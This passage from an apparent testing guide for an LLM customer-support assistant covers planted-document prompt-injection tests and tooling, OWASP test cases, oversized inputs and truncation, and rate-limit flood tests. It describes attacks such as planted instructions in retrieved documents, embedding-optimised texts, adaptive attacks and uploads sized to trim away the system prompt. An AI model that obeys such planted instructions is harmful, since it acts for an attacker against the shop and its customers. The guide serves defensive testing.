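A small number of successful attacks also leaves the true success rate uncertain. Three successes in 60 attempts is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. If a team changes its system prompt and successes fall from three to one, the drop could be due to chance.

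All these calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs of one document aren't independent. Suppose a team runs 20 documents three times each, and one document succeeds every time while the rest always fail. The average success rate is again 5%, but an attacker who finds that document will succeed every time. The team should therefore report the highest success rate for any single document as well as the average, and test varied documents and questions before adding repeats.

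### What the testing tools automate

A small team can run all of this with a short script and a spreadsheet. Existing tools save some of the work, mainly by supplying planted texts and running them repeatedly. The table's details on Promptfoo come from its own guide, and those on *raginject*, garak and PyRIT come from *raginject*'s documentation. The comparison in that documentation dates from October 2026 and was written by the developers of a competing tool, so a team should check the details before choosing.

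| Tool | Planted-document test | Does it test retrieval? |
|---|---|---|
| raginject | 52 built-in documents, inserted in the prompt or written to the store and then removed | Yes, if the application returns its sources |
| promptfoo | A simulated bad passage in the prompt, or generated documents that the team adds to its store | Not built in, but the team's connecting code can return the retrieved passages for checking |
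| garak | Prompts with an instruction buried in other text | No, each test is a single prompt |
| PyRIT | A workflow for indirect prompt injection | Not built in |

raginject matches the three tests most closely. A sample report in its documentation shows that the search returned 19 of 52 planted documents and the model followed 11 of those 19, which makes 11 of 52 end to end. Anyone who counted the missing documents as blocked would claim that the system stopped 79% of the attacks, when the model had resisted only 8 of the 19 it received, or 42%. raginject leaves documents that the search didn't return out of its score for this reason.

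Its documents are always the same, so it's easy to compare versions of a feature, but it doesn't produce new attacks. promptfoo and PyRIT can generate those. garak's prompts don't pass through the product's search, so it is more useful for comparing models before a team picks one than for testing a finished assistant.

raginject's documentation says that a full run costs nothing, but that covers only the scoring. The application still pays for its own model calls. The documentation also warns that a crash can leave planted documents behind, which is another good reason to keep the tests out of the real store. And it found that the same 52 documents gave very different results with different models. With no added defence, one model blocked 21% of them and another 90%. Somebody else's score is therefore a poor guide to how the bicycle shop's assistant will do.

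### What OWASP's guide asks for

Besides its Top 10 list of risks, OWASP publishes an AI Testing Guide that describes tests. According to Srivastava in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, version 1.0 came out in November 2025 and covers applications, models, data and infrastructure. OWASP still classes the guide as an incubator project, its label for early-stage work.

Planting a document falls under AITG-APP-02, "Testing for Indirect Prompt Injection", one of the guide's 32 test cases. *owasp ai testing*, a third-party summary, says the test checks whether content in web pages, documents, emails or database records can manipulate the system. Those sources cover most of the routes in the bicycle shop's list, including the order record. The first suggested steps are to hide instructions in documents and to place malicious content in web pages that the application retrieves.

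Two other cases in OWASP's list look relevant from their titles. AITG-APP-08 covers manipulating embeddings, which is how the optimised texts got through the search, and AITG-APP-06 covers the limits on what an agent may do. A team reporting to a client can cite the case numbers beside its findings, but it should also include the retrieval and direct-test results, because the client can't tell from "passed AITG-APP-02" alone whether the model ever received the planted text.

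## Sending oversized inputs

An oversized input may crash the server or run up the bill, and the tester will notice either quickly. The tester can more easily miss software shortening the input to fit, because the model still writes a fluent answer from what remains. The tester therefore has to read the answers as well as check that the feature is still running.

### The size ladder

The tester asks one question with a known answer at six input sizes. At the bicycle shop, a normal prompt has 2,000 tokens and the application's cap is 8,000. The tester runs all six sizes with the cap on, then again with it off in the test copy, because text can reach the model by routes that the cap doesn't cover. With the cap off, the limit is the model's context window, here 200,000 tokens. The table gives the number of tokens and the desired result for each size.

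| Size | With the 8,000-token cap | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2,000: correct answer | 2,000: correct answer |
| Ten times normal | 20,000: refusal | 20,000: correct answer |
| Just under the limit | 7,900: correct answer | 199,000: correct answer |
| At the limit | 8,000: correct answer | 200,000: error, or an answer cut short |
| Just over the limit | 8,100: refusal | 201,000: error |
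| Far over the limit | 1,000,000: fast refusal | 1,000,000: error |

At $2 per million tokens, sending everything in the right-hand column costs about $3.25 in input tokens, even if every request is accepted. Anthropic warns that pre-call token counts are estimates, so the result exactly at the limit may vary by a few tokens.

The context window has to hold the answer as well as the prompt. In a 200,000-token window, a prompt of 199,900 tokens leaves 100 tokens for the answer. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's models from Claude 4.5 onwards accept such a request, generate text until the window is full and then stop with the stop reason "model_context_window_exceeded". An application that ignores the stop reason will show the customer a cut-off answer as if it were complete.

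Earlier Claude models return an error instead. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* explains that this error replaced silent truncation starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A team should therefore repeat the ladder whenever it changes models.

### Bytes, characters and tokens

A limit on an input's size in one unit, such as bytes, doesn't reliably limit its size in another, such as tokens. Willison (2026), in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, counted about 61,000 tokens in a 15 MB PDF. The test document in LlamaIndex's *Stress-Testing Long Context LLMs with a Recall Task*, a company's annual report, is a 1.9 MB PDF with about 291,000 tokens, nearly five times as many in an eighth of the bytes. The two counts used different tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), but tokenizers don't differ nearly that much on English text. A byte limit protects memory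 and bandwidth, but controlling the bill requires a token limit.

Many applications estimate tokens by dividing the number of characters by four. Using that rule, the shop would enforce its 8,000-token cap by refusing anything over 32,000 characters. But *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that languages such as Chinese, Japanese and Korean need about 2.5 to 4.7 times as many tokens per character as English. In those languages, 32,000 characters could be between 20,000 and 37,600 tokens.

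Some scripts need even more tokens relative to English. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared translations of the same sentences and found that, with GPT-5's tokenizer, Amharic needs about 7.4 times as many tokens as English and the West African script N'Ko needs 8.9 times as many. The ratio also depends on the provider's tokenizer. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, measured 3.2 times the English count for Khmer with OpenAI's tokenizer and 14.3 times with Mistral's. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Serval used for some languages, is a good harmless test input because it has been translated into some 390 languages.

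Even the ranking of languages by token use can change with the unit used to measure text length. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), Bangla used fewer tokens than English per byte but twice as many per character.

A model upgrade can also increase token counts by more than the provider estimates. Willison found that the same system prompt took 5,039 tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 and 7,335 with 4.7, which is 46% more, although Anthropic had announced a maximum increase of about 35%. Serval's English texts came to 84,000 tokens with the current Claude tokenizer and 52,000 to 54,000 with the others. The application should therefore count tokens with the tokenizer of the model it is about to call.

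### Routes around the size check

The typed message is the easiest input to measure, so the tester should run the ladder through the other routes too.

**Compressed files.** Word, Excel and PowerPoint files are ZIP archives, and ordinary ZIP compression can shrink very repetitive text about a thousandfold, so a 1 MB upload could unpack to nearly 1 GB. A tester can make a harmless version by copying one page many times into a Word document, starting small and watching the server's memory. The application should count bytes as it unpacks a file and stop at a limit, because the archive's declared size may be false.

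**Conversation history.** In *Responses API*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported frequent context window errors even though users' messages were very short. The developer suspected file search results or the history that OpenAI loaded automatically. If the shop's application resends old questions and answers, and each exchange adds 600 tokens to the 2,000-token prompt, the twelfth question will exceed the 8,000-token cap. The tester should send at least twelve short messages in one conversation.

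Software that splits documents at blank lines may leave a long parts table as one enormous passage. The tester can check for this by adding a manual without line breaks to the document store and looking at the size of the retrieved passages.

Tool results can be oversized. An order lookup, for example, might return one very long delivery note or a trade customer's entire order history. The application needs to check the length of each result before adding it to the prompt.

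**Long answers.** "List every part in every manual" is a short input, but some models can reply with up to 128,000 tokens, which would cost $1.28 at $10 per million. Long replies can also happen by accident. When Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) asked models to copy out a long series of repeated words, they often kept repeating the word until they hit the output limit. Researchers have also designed inputs to prolong generation.

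### What to record

For every size and route, the tester should note whether the application refused the input before it called the model. The log should include calls to the embedding model too. Peak memory and response time help show where the check happens. If memory rises by hundreds of megabytes before a refusal, the application probably unpacked the file before checking it.

The status code alone can mislead:

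| Code | What it can mean |
|---|---|
| 413 | The request has too many bytes. Anthropic's limit for ordinary model calls is 128 MB, and Cloudflare enforces it before the request reaches Anthropic's API servers. |
| 400 | The prompt has too many tokens, one text field is too long, or the account has reached a spending limit. |
| 500 | Something failed that the developers didn't plan for. |
| 504 | The request timed out. |
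| 200 | The call succeeded, but perhaps with a shortened input or an unfinished answer. If the answer arrives in pieces, an error can still follow. |

Anthropic's *Claude API errors* states that a customer who reaches its own spending limit gets a 400, the same code as for an invalid request. A tester with a small budget cap could therefore mistake a spent budget for a working size check, so the log should include the error message. The message may also reveal a limit that nobody had considered. For example, LoGic142 reported in *Compaction encrypted content too long 400 error* that OpenAI returned a 400 because a single text field was longer than 10,485,760 characters.

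The tester should also compare the number of tokens the application sent with the number the provider billed. If the provider billed far fewer, something probably cut the input on the way. The tester should likewise compare the output tokens received with those billed. In *How do the models handle input sizes over the context window length?*, an OpenAI forum user reported that one of the company's interfaces billed 100 output tokens but returned only 20 when the answer reached its cap. This is only one user's result, but the test takes a minute to repeat.

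### When trimming removes the question

Suppose a customer uploads a 9,000-token manual and asks whether the brake set from her last order will fit her bicycle. The system prompt and tool descriptions take 800 tokens and the question takes 200, for a total of 10,000. The application must drop 2,000 tokens to meet its 8,000-token cap.

If it keeps the first 8,000 tokens, it drops the last 1,800 tokens of the manual and the entire question. The model receives instructions to help customers, followed by most of a brake manual, and may well write a neat, confident summary of how to fit brakes, which the customer didn't ask for.

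If it keeps the last 8,000 tokens, it drops the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the first 1,200 tokens of the manual. The model still receives the question, but it can no longer look up her order and doesn't have the shop's rule against promising that a part will fit. It may say yes based on the manual alone. Customers choose what to upload, so one of them could also remove the shop's rules on purpose with a file of the right length.

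The application should have subtracted the fixed parts first. That leaves 7,000 tokens for the manual (8,000 − 800 − 200), and if the input is still too long, the application should cut only the manual. If the model's context window sets the limit, the application must also subtract the length of the longest permitted answer.

Trimming can happen at the provider too. OpenAI's Responses interface has a truncation setting that is off by default, so an input that is too long fails with a 400 error. If the setting is "auto", OpenAI drops parts of the conversation instead. OpenAI's *Class Response.Truncation* says these come from the middle, but a developer on the forum quoted wording in 2026 that says they come from the beginning. A team may be using "auto" without knowing it. ammario (2025), a developer of a coding tool, made the tool add it to every request so that long conversations would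 continue without errors.

The setting can also cut text well below the documented limit. In *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that OpenAI's counter gave 136,958 tokens for a long message to gpt-5.2 with truncation off and 72,002 with it on. Two messages of about 68,000 tokens each went through whole. The cut seemed to depend on the size of a single message, so it could affect an application that pastes a long file into the prompt. The tests don't show which part of the text OpenAI removed.

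To detect truncation, the tester can add an instruction to the test copy's system prompt to end every answer with a made-up word, and ask for a different made-up word in the question. If either word is missing from the answer, the tester can check the logged prompt to see whether the application removed the request for it. The log doesn't show what the provider removed, so the tester needs the billed token count to check for that.

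### Whether long inputs still get correct answers

A feature can accept a long document in full and still miss the line needed to answer a question. To test this, the shop's tester can invent a bicycle frame, write that it takes a 160 mm brake disc, and place that sentence near the start, middle or end of a long manual. Twenty trials at each position cost about $1.20 in total at the 8,000-token cap, or about $24 near 200,000 tokens. The tester should also run trials without the sentence, where the correct answer is that the disc size isn't in the manual.

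The three positions come from *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues. According to the summary in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026), models did best when the information was at the beginning or end of the input, and accuracy fell by more than 30% when it was in the middle. Those models are long out of date. Chroma ran a similar test in 2025 with 18 models, eight lengths and 11 positions, and found that accuracy fell with length but hardly varied with position. Position may therefore matter less than it did, but testing three positions takes little more work than testing one.

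Chroma also gave models 306 questions about past conversations, once with the full history of about 113,000 tokens and once with only the 300 or so relevant tokens. Every model did better with the short version. On the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 once replied that the dates it needed weren't there, although they were. GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong answer when a similar but incorrect statement was nearby. A support assistant that admits it can't find the answer does less harm than one that invents a disc size, so the tester should count the two failures separately. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it has a commercial interest in short prompts, but it published its code so others can check the result.

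Researchers disagree about whether length itself causes these errors. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam problems word for word, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and when the researchers hid the filler from the model but kept the same distance between the facts and the question. The size of the drop varied by model. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost one point on the exam questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6. Claude then scored below random guessing, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer.

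Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hiding the filler creates gaps unlike anything in a model's training. In Liu's own test, models had to look up a code number in a long text. With ordinary filler, one small model answered at least 96% of questions correctly at 32,000 tokens. Its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the filler consisted of similar statements, some giving a different number for the same item.

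That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a text with two codes for the same item has no single correct answer. Liu also tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters on the lookup task, far smaller than most commercial models. Blank space did hurt one of those models on exam questions, so both papers may be right, and length may harm reasoning more than lookup.

*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four flagship models on long searches. The models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers long before the context window was full. Anthropic also acknowledges in its documentation that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows. An input can therefore fit inside the window and still be too long for the model to handle well.

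A shop that pads its test with random text will probably get flattering results. Manuals for similar frames with other disc sizes are better padding, because they resemble what the search would return and still leave one correct answer. If the shop's document store contains two contradictory editions of a manual, removing the old one may help more than shortening the prompt.

### Fixes and what they cost customers

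OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption recommends size limits, timeouts and a design that keeps part of the service working under heavy load. Each of the usual fixes makes the feature worse for somebody:

| Failure | Usual fix | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| A large file fills the server's memory | A byte limit at the edge, meaning the first server to receive the request, and a second limit on the unpacked size | Scanned manuals may fail although they contain little text |
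| A small file becomes a huge prompt | A token count before every model call | A short delay, and less room for some languages |
| The model writes for too long | An output cap | Some useful answers stop in mid-sentence |
| One request ties up a connection for minutes | A timeout | Some slow but valid questions fail |
| Trimming removes the rules or the question | Trimming that cuts only documents and old messages | The missing page may be the one the customer needed |
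| A document is too long for one call | Splitting it and combining the results | More waiting, and missed connections between parts |
| Software shortens the input silently | A refusal that states the limit | The customer has to shorten the file herself |

The token cap allows some customers much less text than others. Serval found that French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English, so the 8,000-token cap gives a French customer the equivalent of about 5,100 to 6,100 English tokens. Someone writing in N'Ko gets the equivalent of about 900. A shop with many customers who write in such languages should choose a higher cap and rely more on its daily spending limit.

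Limits also go out of date. *Code Suggestions API returns 500 error for payloads ≥100k characters*, an issue filed with the software company GitLab, reported that its coding assistant failed on inputs of 100,000 characters or more because of an old token limit. At four characters per token, that is about 25,000 tokens, an eighth of what the model could handle. The proposed new limit of 640,000 characters also assumed four characters per token. Chinese text, at 2.5 times as many tokens per character as English, would reach 400,000 tokens at that limit, twice the model's window.

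The same issue includes a request for GitLab to shorten long inputs automatically instead of returning an error. Users may well prefer that, and it is reasonable if the feature tells them what it left out. A coding assistant can often drop distant code without much harm. The bicycle shop is better off refusing with a message such as "This manual is too long. Please upload only the pages about brakes", because a customer who doesn't know that pages were left out may buy the wrong part.

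Splitting avoids the refusal but is slow. A 100,000-token manual takes 15 calls at 7,000 tokens each and costs about $0.23 in input before the final call that combines the results. If the shop counts model calls against its limit of ten a minute, one legitimate question would exceed it.

Splitting can also lose the answer. LlamaIndex hid one sentence at 11 positions in the annual report, which was too long for the models of November 2023. GPT-4 found it at eight positions when it revised a running answer part by part, but at only two when it summarised the parts and then combined the summaries. At two of the three positions where the first method failed, the final answer was "Repeat the original answer." *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) concludes that splitting suits tasks that need little synthesis across the whole text. By that standard, it suits finding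 one disc size but not checking whether two chapters contradict each other.

For questions that need reasoning, Du and colleagues suggest having the model copy out the relevant facts and then answer from a new, shorter prompt. This improved GPT-4o's score on a long-input benchmark by up to 4%. The customer has to wait for a second model call, and any fact the model fails to copy will be missing from the new prompt.

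## Sending requests in a rapid loop

A customer with a short script can send hundreds of questions while another customer types one. The flood test checks whether the limits calculated earlier hold against the script and how the script affects the other customer. Only a few minutes of the test need the real model, and the rest can run against a stub, a small program that stands in for the model and costs nothing.

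### What hosts and providers allow

A flood also reaches the company's web host, login service and model provider, so the tester should check their rules first. The large cloud hosts distinguish load tests from simulated attacks. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Testing Policy*, which covers tests sent from Amazon's rented servers, allows heavy traffic if the target is expected to handle it. A test meant to overwhelm the target is a denial-of-service simulation. AWS's *DDoS Simulation Testing Policy* permits those only through pre-approved partners, against targets in accounts subscribed to its Shield Advanced service.

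Microsoft's *Penetration Testing and Security Research Rules of Engagement* encourages customers to load-test their own applications with the traffic they expect, including surges, but prohibits any denial-of-service testing. On Azure, the ban also covers simulated attacks unless the customer uses an approved testing partner.

Other hosts have different rules. Heroku's *Load Testing Guidelines* allow up to 10,000 requests a second on its shared servers without approval, one test at a time, and require two business days' notice for anything above that. Vercel allows load tests only on its Enterprise plan and will probably block the addresses behind an unannounced one (Hai, 2025, *What is Vercel's policy regarding load testing deployments?*). Its rule applies to tests of any size, so even a small flood could break it.

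Auth0, a login service, requires testers to request a load test two weeks ahead and get written approval. Testers can avoid most login traffic by signing in once per test account and reusing the session.

The rate-limit pages of OpenAI and Anthropic have no separate rule on load tests. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from disrupting the service or getting around its rate limits. A test that stops when it reaches a limit is probably acceptable, but spreading it over several organisations to get past the limit isn't.

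The easiest way to avoid trouble with the host is to run both the application and the stub on the team's own computer. The tester then needs the hosted copy only to check things the computer can't reproduce, such as whether several servers share one request count.

### The first run, against a stub

Hai also recommends replacing third-party services with mock responses during load tests, because a flood of requests can run up charges on those services too. For the bicycle shop, the stub waits 12 seconds, returns a fixed answer in pieces and reports 2,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, so the application's spending counter rises as if the calls cost money. The stub logs when each call starts and ends, and when the application drops the connection.

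The stub also needs settings that make it reject calls, hang, break off in the middle of an answer, or request another order lookup every time. With the last setting, the application should stop at its cap of five tool rounds.

The tester raises the number of simultaneous calls in four steps. At each step, a script starts one worker per call, and each worker sends a question, waits for the answer, then sends the next. The table shows what would happen with normal questions if nothing limited the calls, at the real model's price of $0.008 a call.

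| Calls open at once | Calls per minute | Cost per minute on the real model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $0.04 |
| 5 | 25 | $0.20 |
| 20 | 100 | $0.80 |
| 100 | 500 | $4.00 |

A worker that receives a refusal should wait a second before trying again. Otherwise 100 workers could send thousands of requests a second and turn a load test into an attack on the host.

These workers also slow down when the server does, because they wait for each answer before sending the next question. An attacker doesn't have to wait, so the tester should repeat the run at a fixed rate, such as ten new questions a second, even if earlier ones are still unanswered.

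In an example from Hai, 1,000 connections can serve 4,000 ordinary web requests a second if each takes a quarter of a second, but only about 83 model calls a second if each takes 12 seconds.

### Short bursts and sustained load

For the burst, the tester sends 100 questions at the same moment from one account. If the only limit is a bucket of ten calls that refills at ten a minute, ten should succeed. If 40 succeed, four servers are probably keeping separate counts.

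If the number of successful requests is a little over ten and changes from run to run, the application may be reading the count and updating it in separate steps. Several simultaneous requests can then read the same count and all get through. A loop that sends one request at a time will never trigger this. Once the team adds a cap of four open calls per user, only four of the 100 should succeed.

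A sustained run tests the daily limit. An account that makes ten calls at the start and ten more each minute reaches 125 calls, the most that a $1 daily limit allows, after about eleven and a half minutes. A 15-minute run should therefore end in refusals. It can also reveal memory use that keeps climbing or a queue that never empties.

Hosts that add servers automatically need time to do so. Hai advises testing bursts and sustained load separately, and allowing two to three minutes for Vercel's newer system to scale up. Slow answers in the first minutes of a run may therefore be caused by the host rather than the application's design.

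### Changing the sender and the question

The tester then repeats the flood from different sources:

| Source | Desired result |
|---|---|
| One account in two browsers | Both share one allowance |
| One account through two network addresses | Both share one allowance |
| Two accounts through one address | Each has its own allowance |
| Ten accounts at once | Each has its own allowance until the cap for the whole feature stops them all |
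| No login | A refusal before any search or model call |

To test the spending cap for the whole feature, the tester can lower it to $1 on the test copy. The tester should also switch off the limit on open calls, because that limit would slow the burst. Ten accounts then spend $0.80 in their opening burst of 100 calls and should reach the spending cap about 15 seconds later.

The tester should also vary the question, comparing a short one about opening hours with one at the 8,000-token size cap and one that needs several tool calls. If the application accepts ten of each per minute, it is limiting the number of requests without accounting for the tokens and tool calls each one uses.

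File uploads need a separate test run because they may have their own limit. OpenAI allows 300 requests a minute to add files to each vector store, a searchable document collection that it hosts. If the bicycle shop keeps every customer's files in the same store, someone who asks no questions but uploads five small files a second could block all other uploads.

### A client that disconnects

When a customer closes the page, the model may keep generating text at the company's expense. To test this, the tester sends a question, closes the connection after one second and checks the stub's log to see whether the application also dropped its call to the model. Vercel's documentation page *Stopping Streams* describes the usual fix, in which the server forwards the browser's abort signal to the model call.

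The saving depends on the provider. OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many model providers, says that closing a streaming connection immediately stops processing and billing at OpenAI, Anthropic and several others. But if the provider doesn't support cancellation, or the application asked for the answer in one piece, the model keeps generating and OpenRouter bills for the complete response.

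Some applications let the model continue after a customer loses her signal so that she can pick up the answer later. Vercel's *Abort breaks resumable streams* recommends a separate stop request for that design, and warns developers not to send it when a user just leaves the page. The company then pays for some answers that nobody reads, and has to rely on the caps on output and open calls to limit that cost.

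Disconnects can also make the count of open calls too high or too low. If the application subtracts a call only when an answer finishes normally, a customer with a cap of four could lose access after four dropped connections. If it subtracts the call at the disconnect but the model keeps generating, an attacker can connect and disconnect repeatedly until hundreds of model calls are running while the application counts none.

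The tester can check for both by disconnecting ten times, asking an ordinary question and comparing the application's count with the stub's. If the counts differ, cleanup code is a likely cause. Current versions of Vercel's tools report a client disconnect and an explicit abort through different flags, so code that checks only one flag can miss the other event.

### Retries that multiply a failure

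In the earlier example, nested retries turned one question into nine calls. If the page in the customer's browser also tries three times, the total is 27. The tester can find the real number by setting the stub to fail every call, sending one question and counting the calls that arrive.

Retries also add time. OpenAI points out that a timeout on each attempt isn't necessarily a deadline for the whole operation. With a 60-second timeout and nine attempts, one question can hold a connection for nine minutes. If a retry restarts the whole question after the email tool has already run, the customer may get the same email twice. In the test, the stubbed email tool will record the duplicate.

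The usual fix is to retry in one layer only, with a limit on attempts and another on total time. The delay should grow after each failure:

wait before retry k = b × 2^(k − 1) + a random amount

If b is one second, the waits are a little over 1, 2 and 4 seconds. The random part stops clients that failed at the same time from all retrying at once. If the provider sends a Retry-After header, which gives a wait in seconds, OpenAI advises waiting at least that long, plus a small random delay.

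Some errors don't go away on a retry:

| Response from the provider | What the application should do |
|---|---|
| 429, ordinary rate limit | Wait as long as the header says, then retry |
| 429 with the code "slow_down" (OpenAI) | Wait, send less traffic and increase it gradually |
| 503 or 529, provider overloaded | Retry with growing delays |
| 429 with the code "enforced_spend_limit_reached" (Anthropic) | Stop, because Anthropic has paused the account |
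| An error after part of the answer has arrived | Don't repeat the request automatically |

In the third row, OpenAI uses 503 for a temporarily overloaded model, and Anthropic uses 529 for an overloaded service. The stub should produce every response in the table, since the tester can't make a real provider overloaded on demand.

### A short run on the real model

If the test copy and the real shop belong to the same organisation, they share the provider's limits, so a flood in the test copy could stop the real assistant. To prevent this, the tester can put the test copy in its own workspace, a subdivision of the company's account, with a low limit. At Anthropic this has to be a new workspace because the default one can't have its own spending limit, and Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* states that it can't have its own rate limits either. Testing with a different model may not prevent the problem,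 because some OpenAI models share a limit.

A low token limit also makes it cheap to demonstrate that the limit can be exhausted. If the workspace allows 40,000 input tokens a minute, 20 normal calls in a minute use them all and cost $0.16.

The tester runs each of the four steps for one minute, using a new account each time. If the application's limits work, it will accept at most 65 calls in total, which cost $0.52. If they don't, the bill will be about $5. A budget cap of $2 lets the run finish if the limits work and stops it early if they fail.

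During the flood, a tester sends an ordinary question from a second account every ten seconds. If the provider starts refusing these questions, the flood from the first account has used up the quota that the company's customers share.

The shop's real limits lead to the same result. Anthropic's entry tier allows 2 million input tokens a minute for Claude Sonnet 5.5. A user who sends ten questions a minute at the 8,000-token cap uses 80,000 tokens a minute, so 25 such users can use up the quota without breaking the shop's rules.

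Tool calls can make it much easier to exceed the quota. If the application checks only the first prompt and doesn't cap tool rounds, the 20-round question from the earlier calculation sends 480,000 input tokens. Ten such questions a minute need 4.8 million tokens, more than twice the quota, unless most of the text comes from the provider's cache. Limiting that user to four open questions at a time would hold them to about 480,000 tokens a minute, because each question takes four minutes (20 rounds of 12 seconds).

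Providers also differ in how they count output towards rate limits. OpenAI counts each request as its output cap or its estimated size, whichever is larger. With a 25,000-token output cap, a limit of 1 million tokens a minute allows only 40 requests a minute, even if each uses 2,400 tokens. Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores the cap. Databricks, a data company that also hosts models, reserves tokens in advance and corrects the count afterwards. A high output cap that is harmless with one provider can therefore let a few users exhaust the quota at another.

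OpenAI can refuse traffic that rises too quickly even if it is within the other limits, so a refusal during the test doesn't necessarily mean that the quota has run out. OpenAI advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to grow by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. A hundred open calls with normal questions would reach that rate. With questions at the size cap, going from 20 open calls to 100 would raise the rate from 800,000 tokens a minute to 4 million, so the tester should use only the stub for that step.

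Anthropic may also enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second. If it did the same with the entry tier's limit of 4,000 a minute, the limit would be about 67 a second, and the 100 calls that the last step sends at once would exceed it.

### What to record

| Measurement | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Calls accepted before the first 429 | Whether the limit works as configured |
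| Who refused the call | If the provider did, the application's own limits are too loose or missing |
| The Retry-After value | Whether the application states a wait, and whether a request after that wait succeeds |
| The second account's waiting time and errors, before, during and after the flood | Whether one user can slow down or block another |
| The most calls open at once, in the application's count and the stub's | Calls that the application has lost track of |
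| Money spent, according to the application and the provider | Calls that the application doesn't charge to anyone |
| Tokens remaining, from the headers in the provider's responses | How much of the shared quota one user can take |

The second account's waiting time is easy to overlook because its questions may still succeed. If the server handles 50 calls at once and the flood keeps 100 open, a new question waits behind 50 queued calls. If each call takes 12 seconds, the answer arrives after about 24 seconds instead of 12.

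### Choosing the limits

Each failure in the test points to a particular fix. The values in the last column fit the bicycle shop's figures. Another team should start from its own traffic logs and set limits a little above what its busiest real customers need.

| Failure | Usual fix | Value for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous requests reach the model | Check the login before any search or model call | All requests |
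| One account sends too much | A limit per user, with one count across all servers | Ten a minute and $1 a day |
| Many accounts together spend too much | A limit for the whole feature | $50 an hour |
| Expensive questions count the same as cheap ones | A limit in tokens or money | 24,000 tokens a minute per user |
| Slow answers take every connection | A cap on calls in flight | Four per user, 50 in total |
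| Waiting times keep growing | A bounded queue, which refuses new requests when full | 125 places |
| One failure causes many calls | One layer of retries with growing random delays | Three attempts |
| The model keeps asking for tools | A cap on tool rounds | Five |
| Spending continues past the budget | A budget cap that includes the cost of open calls | The monthly budget |

The maximum queue length depends on how long customers will wait. At about 4.2 finished calls a second, the last of 125 people in the queue waits 30 seconds. With a longer queue, the shop may pay for answers to customers who have already left. The OWASP entry on unbounded consumption recommends limiting queued actions. When the queue is full, the bicycle shop's assistant could show links to matching help articles instead of calling the model.

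The application enforces all these limits, so they don't help if someone steals the shop's provider key and calls the model directly. A spending limit at the provider would still help.

**Limits by network address.** Limiting requests by network address works without a login, but many people can share an address. An office or university often sends all its traffic through one, and mobile networks do the same for large numbers of phones. Thirty bicycle mechanics might then have to share a limit of ten requests a minute.

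The same limit barely slows an attacker who can change IP addresses. Rented servers and proxy services provide new ones cheaply, and a home connection using IPv6, the newer address system, usually comes with more addresses than the application could list.

The address can also be wrong if the application is behind a load balancer, because it may receive the load balancer's address for every visitor and treat all customers as one. Developers often fix this by reading the visitor's address from a request header. If the application accepts that header from anyone, an attacker can put a new address in each request. OWASP recommends limiting by account, key or session, and using the address or a device fingerprint only if the application has no reliable identity to use.

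**Limits that lock out other customers.** An attacker can turn any shared limit against the people who share it. The number of accounts needed is

accounts needed = shared limit ÷ limit per user

If the provider allows 2 million tokens a minute in total and each user can use 80,000, 25 users at their individual limit can lock everyone else out. If the limit applies to an office's IP address, with no separate limit for each person, one person can lock out the whole office. Lowering the shared limit saves money but makes a lockout easier to cause.

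If the shop offers the assistant without a login and counts questions by the email address a visitor types in, an attacker can type someone else's address and use up that person's allowance. The shop should count by something the attacker can't choose, such as a verified account.

The shop can also hold back part of the shared limit. In Anthropic's example, an organisation with a limit of 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The shop could send questions from new accounts through a restricted workspace and keep the rest of the limit for customers who have bought before. A flood from new accounts would then lock out other new customers, but not those who have bought before.

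OWASP suggests making new accounts harder to create, for example with a CAPTCHA or an identity check. Each check also puts off some real customers, so a shop that sells brake pads may reasonably require only a confirmed email address.

Rate limits slow attackers who need many attempts to find a prompt that works. OWASP calculates that 10,000 attempts at one a minute take about a week. Under the shop's daily limit of 125 normal calls, one account would need 80 days. Rate limits don't protect against a planted manual, which works without any requests from the attacker.

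## Published experiments on defences against indirect prompt injection

Published defences against instructions planted in documents take four approaches. The first marks or repeats text in the prompt so that the customer's question stands out from the documents. The second trains the model to ignore instructions in documents, and the third uses detectors to screen documents before the model receives them. These three aim to make the model obey planted instructions less often. The fourth limits what the model can do, whatever it reads, on the assumption that it will sometimes obey them.

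Papers that propose a defence usually report that it stops nearly all attacks, but the result depends heavily on whether the attacks are static or adaptive. Static attacks come from a fixed list written without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, the attacker keeps revising the text to get past that particular defence. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model carries out the planted instruction. For the same defence, it can be 1% with static attacks and 95% with adaptive ones.

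### AgentDojo, a common test

Many of the experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It tests agents, which are models that call tools over several rounds to finish a task. The benchmark has 97 tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, communication, banking and travel) and 629 attack cases, according to *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025). In an attack case, the agent gets a user's request and working tools, and a tool returns data that contains a planted instruction.

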